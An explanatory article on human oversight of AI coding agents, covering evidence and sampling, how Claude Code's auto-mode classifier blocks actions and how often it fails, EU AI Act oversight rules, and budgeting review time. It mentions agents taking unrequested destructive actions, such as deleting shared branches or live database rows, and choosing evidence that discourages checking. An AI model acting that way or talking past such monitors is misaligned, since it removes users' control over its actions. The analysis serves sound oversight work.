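### Evidence and samples

An agent can make its work easier to check by delivering evidence with it. Agents from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, attach demonstrations of their changes, and users can try the modified software on the agent's remote desktop. More than 30% of the code changes that Cursor merges come from agents running in its cloud. That suggests its developers find the arrangement workable, though Cursor has a commercial interest in it, and the figure doesn't measure how much checking time the evidence saves.

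People may accept the evidence instead of checking the result. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct because it passed its tests, and other research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The agent also chooses what to show. A screenshot of the web page with its new date would have been accurate, but the developer would have felt less need to check anything else. Showing more evidence doesn't necessarily help. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it.

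A user with many similar results can check a random sample. Suppose an agent has sorted 100 expense claims and got 5 wrong. If the user checks 20, she does a fifth of the checking, but she has a 32% chance of finding none of the errors, and on average four of the five are among the 80 she doesn't check. Sampling works much better for recurring mistakes. If the agent has misread the currency on every claim from Switzerland, she will probably notice soon and can correct the instruction for all of them. Since rare errors usually get through, sampling suits work where one bad result does little harm. It also gives her a record of the agent's reliability, which she needs before she can sensibly give the agent more freedom.

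### How auto mode approves actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, software approves actions in place of the user. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and said in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps on those plans.

Actions that only read, such as searching files, go ahead without review, as do any that fit a narrow rule the user has written. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which allows or blocks each one.

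According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", for example, the agent may not go on to delete branches from a shared server.

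The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage re-examines whatever the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

When the classifier blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a low rate of false alarms matters. False alarms alone would reach the limit of twenty after about 235 ordinary actions at a rate of 8.5%, but only after about 5,000 at 0.4%. A few actions, such as sending private code to an outside address, are always blocked in auto mode, so the user has to leave that mode or run the command herself.

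Automated monitors also miss some misbehaviour, so auto mode makes unattended work safer but not safe.

Automated review of finished code involves a similar trade-off. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an automated reviewer read each piece of code eight times. Telling it to look for whatever the visible tests didn't cover raised the number of defects it caught from 33 to 67 out of 110, but also raised the rate of false alarms on correct code by 20.7 percentage points. Someone has to investigate each false alarm.

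### Whether auto mode prevents harm

The classifier did far better than the 1,053 testers at stopping dangerous commands, but the testers were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (at the level of deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

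These percentages can't show which mode is safer because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would then have contained serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. The ranking reverses whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. The post doesn't give the flagging rates.

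Users also chose their own mode at the time. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because they knew the work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions probably run longer and so contain more actions that could go wrong, which would make the 2.4% more impressive. Randomly assigning sessions to the two modes and grading all of them would settle most of this.

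Anthropic sells the product and chose the measure. It also reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, but keen users may have switched first, and someone has to review the extra changes. The classifier may well be safer than the way most people answer prompts, but it is less clear that it is safer than careful reading. Anthropic doesn't claim that it is, and in an earlier post it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

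### When the law requires a human overseer

Companies can't always choose how much human oversight to have. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, override its output and stop it.

The duty doesn't apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. By late October, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*.

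Picking the best 5 of 60 job applicants would probably count as high-risk, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, but changing dates on a website normally wouldn't. Suppose a large employer receives 600 applications a day and has one person confirm each of the agent's decisions. In an eight-hour day, she has 48 seconds for each. If a proper reading takes 5 minutes, she can read 96 and has to confirm the other 504 unread, so the agent in effect decides most applications even though a person has confirmed them all.

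Mitchell and colleagues make the general criticism that oversight rules describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a practitioner warns against treating oversight as a "panacea". Tomašev and colleagues worry about what others have called a moral crumple zone, where a person has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there only to take the blame.

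Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but it doesn't require a person to approve every decision. This seems to leave room for sampling and risk-based approval. Employers may still have someone sign off on every decision because that is easy to document. A regulator could discourage this by asking how many decisions each overseer handles and how long they spend on each.

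One reply is that some decisions need a person, however much work that takes. The law already requires this for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, although there are exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The audit sign-offs that Hydari and Muzaffar expect firms to keep in-house are a similar case.

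Whether this reply succeeds depends on the person's role. If she is there only to catch errors, and software catches more of them, it is hard to justify requiring her. But an applicant who loses a job may also be owed someone who can explain the decision, reconsider it and answer for it, and a more accurate classifier doesn't provide that. The reply still doesn't justify the 504 signatures given without reading. If each decision needs 5 minutes of a person's time, the employer has to hire more people or make fewer decisions.

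### Spending one hour of attention

Turan treats human attention as a limited resource that the approval policy uses up. Suppose the developer has one hour to check her agents' work, and she catches 80% of the bad results she checks. The agents have finished 40 low-stakes tasks, such as reformatting documents, and 10 medium-stakes ones, such as internal reports. They have also prepared two changes to the live customer database, which will not run until she has had a chance to look at them. These figures are invented.

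| Stakes | Tasks | Chance of a bad result | Loss from a bad result | Time to check one | Loss avoided per minute of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 5% | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 0.4 minutes |
| Medium | 10 | 10% | 120 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| High | 2 | 5% | 3,000 minutes | 15 minutes | 8 minutes |

Checking everything would take two hours. She should start with the database changes, which take 30 minutes, while she is still fresh. If the law or her employer required a person to sign them off, she would have to check them anyway. Her guess that a bad database change would lose 3,000 minutes (50 hours) needn't be accurate, because those changes come first as long as the loss would be more than 12 hours.

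She would avoid the largest loss today by spending the other 30 minutes on six medium-stakes tasks, but then she would never find out whether the low-stakes work was getting worse. She could instead check five medium-stakes tasks and five random low-stakes ones each day. She would learn very little from the first five low-stakes checks, but after ten days she would have done 50.

This allocation avoids an expected loss of 290 minutes. Checking half of each group would also take an hour, and would avoid only 176.

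The five medium-stakes tasks she leaves unchecked should be the ones that have automated tests or are easiest to undo. Checking them too would take 25 minutes and avoid an expected loss of up to 48, so it may be worth finding the time. The other 35 low-stakes tasks aren't worth checking even if she has time, because it would take 35 minutes to avoid a loss of 14.
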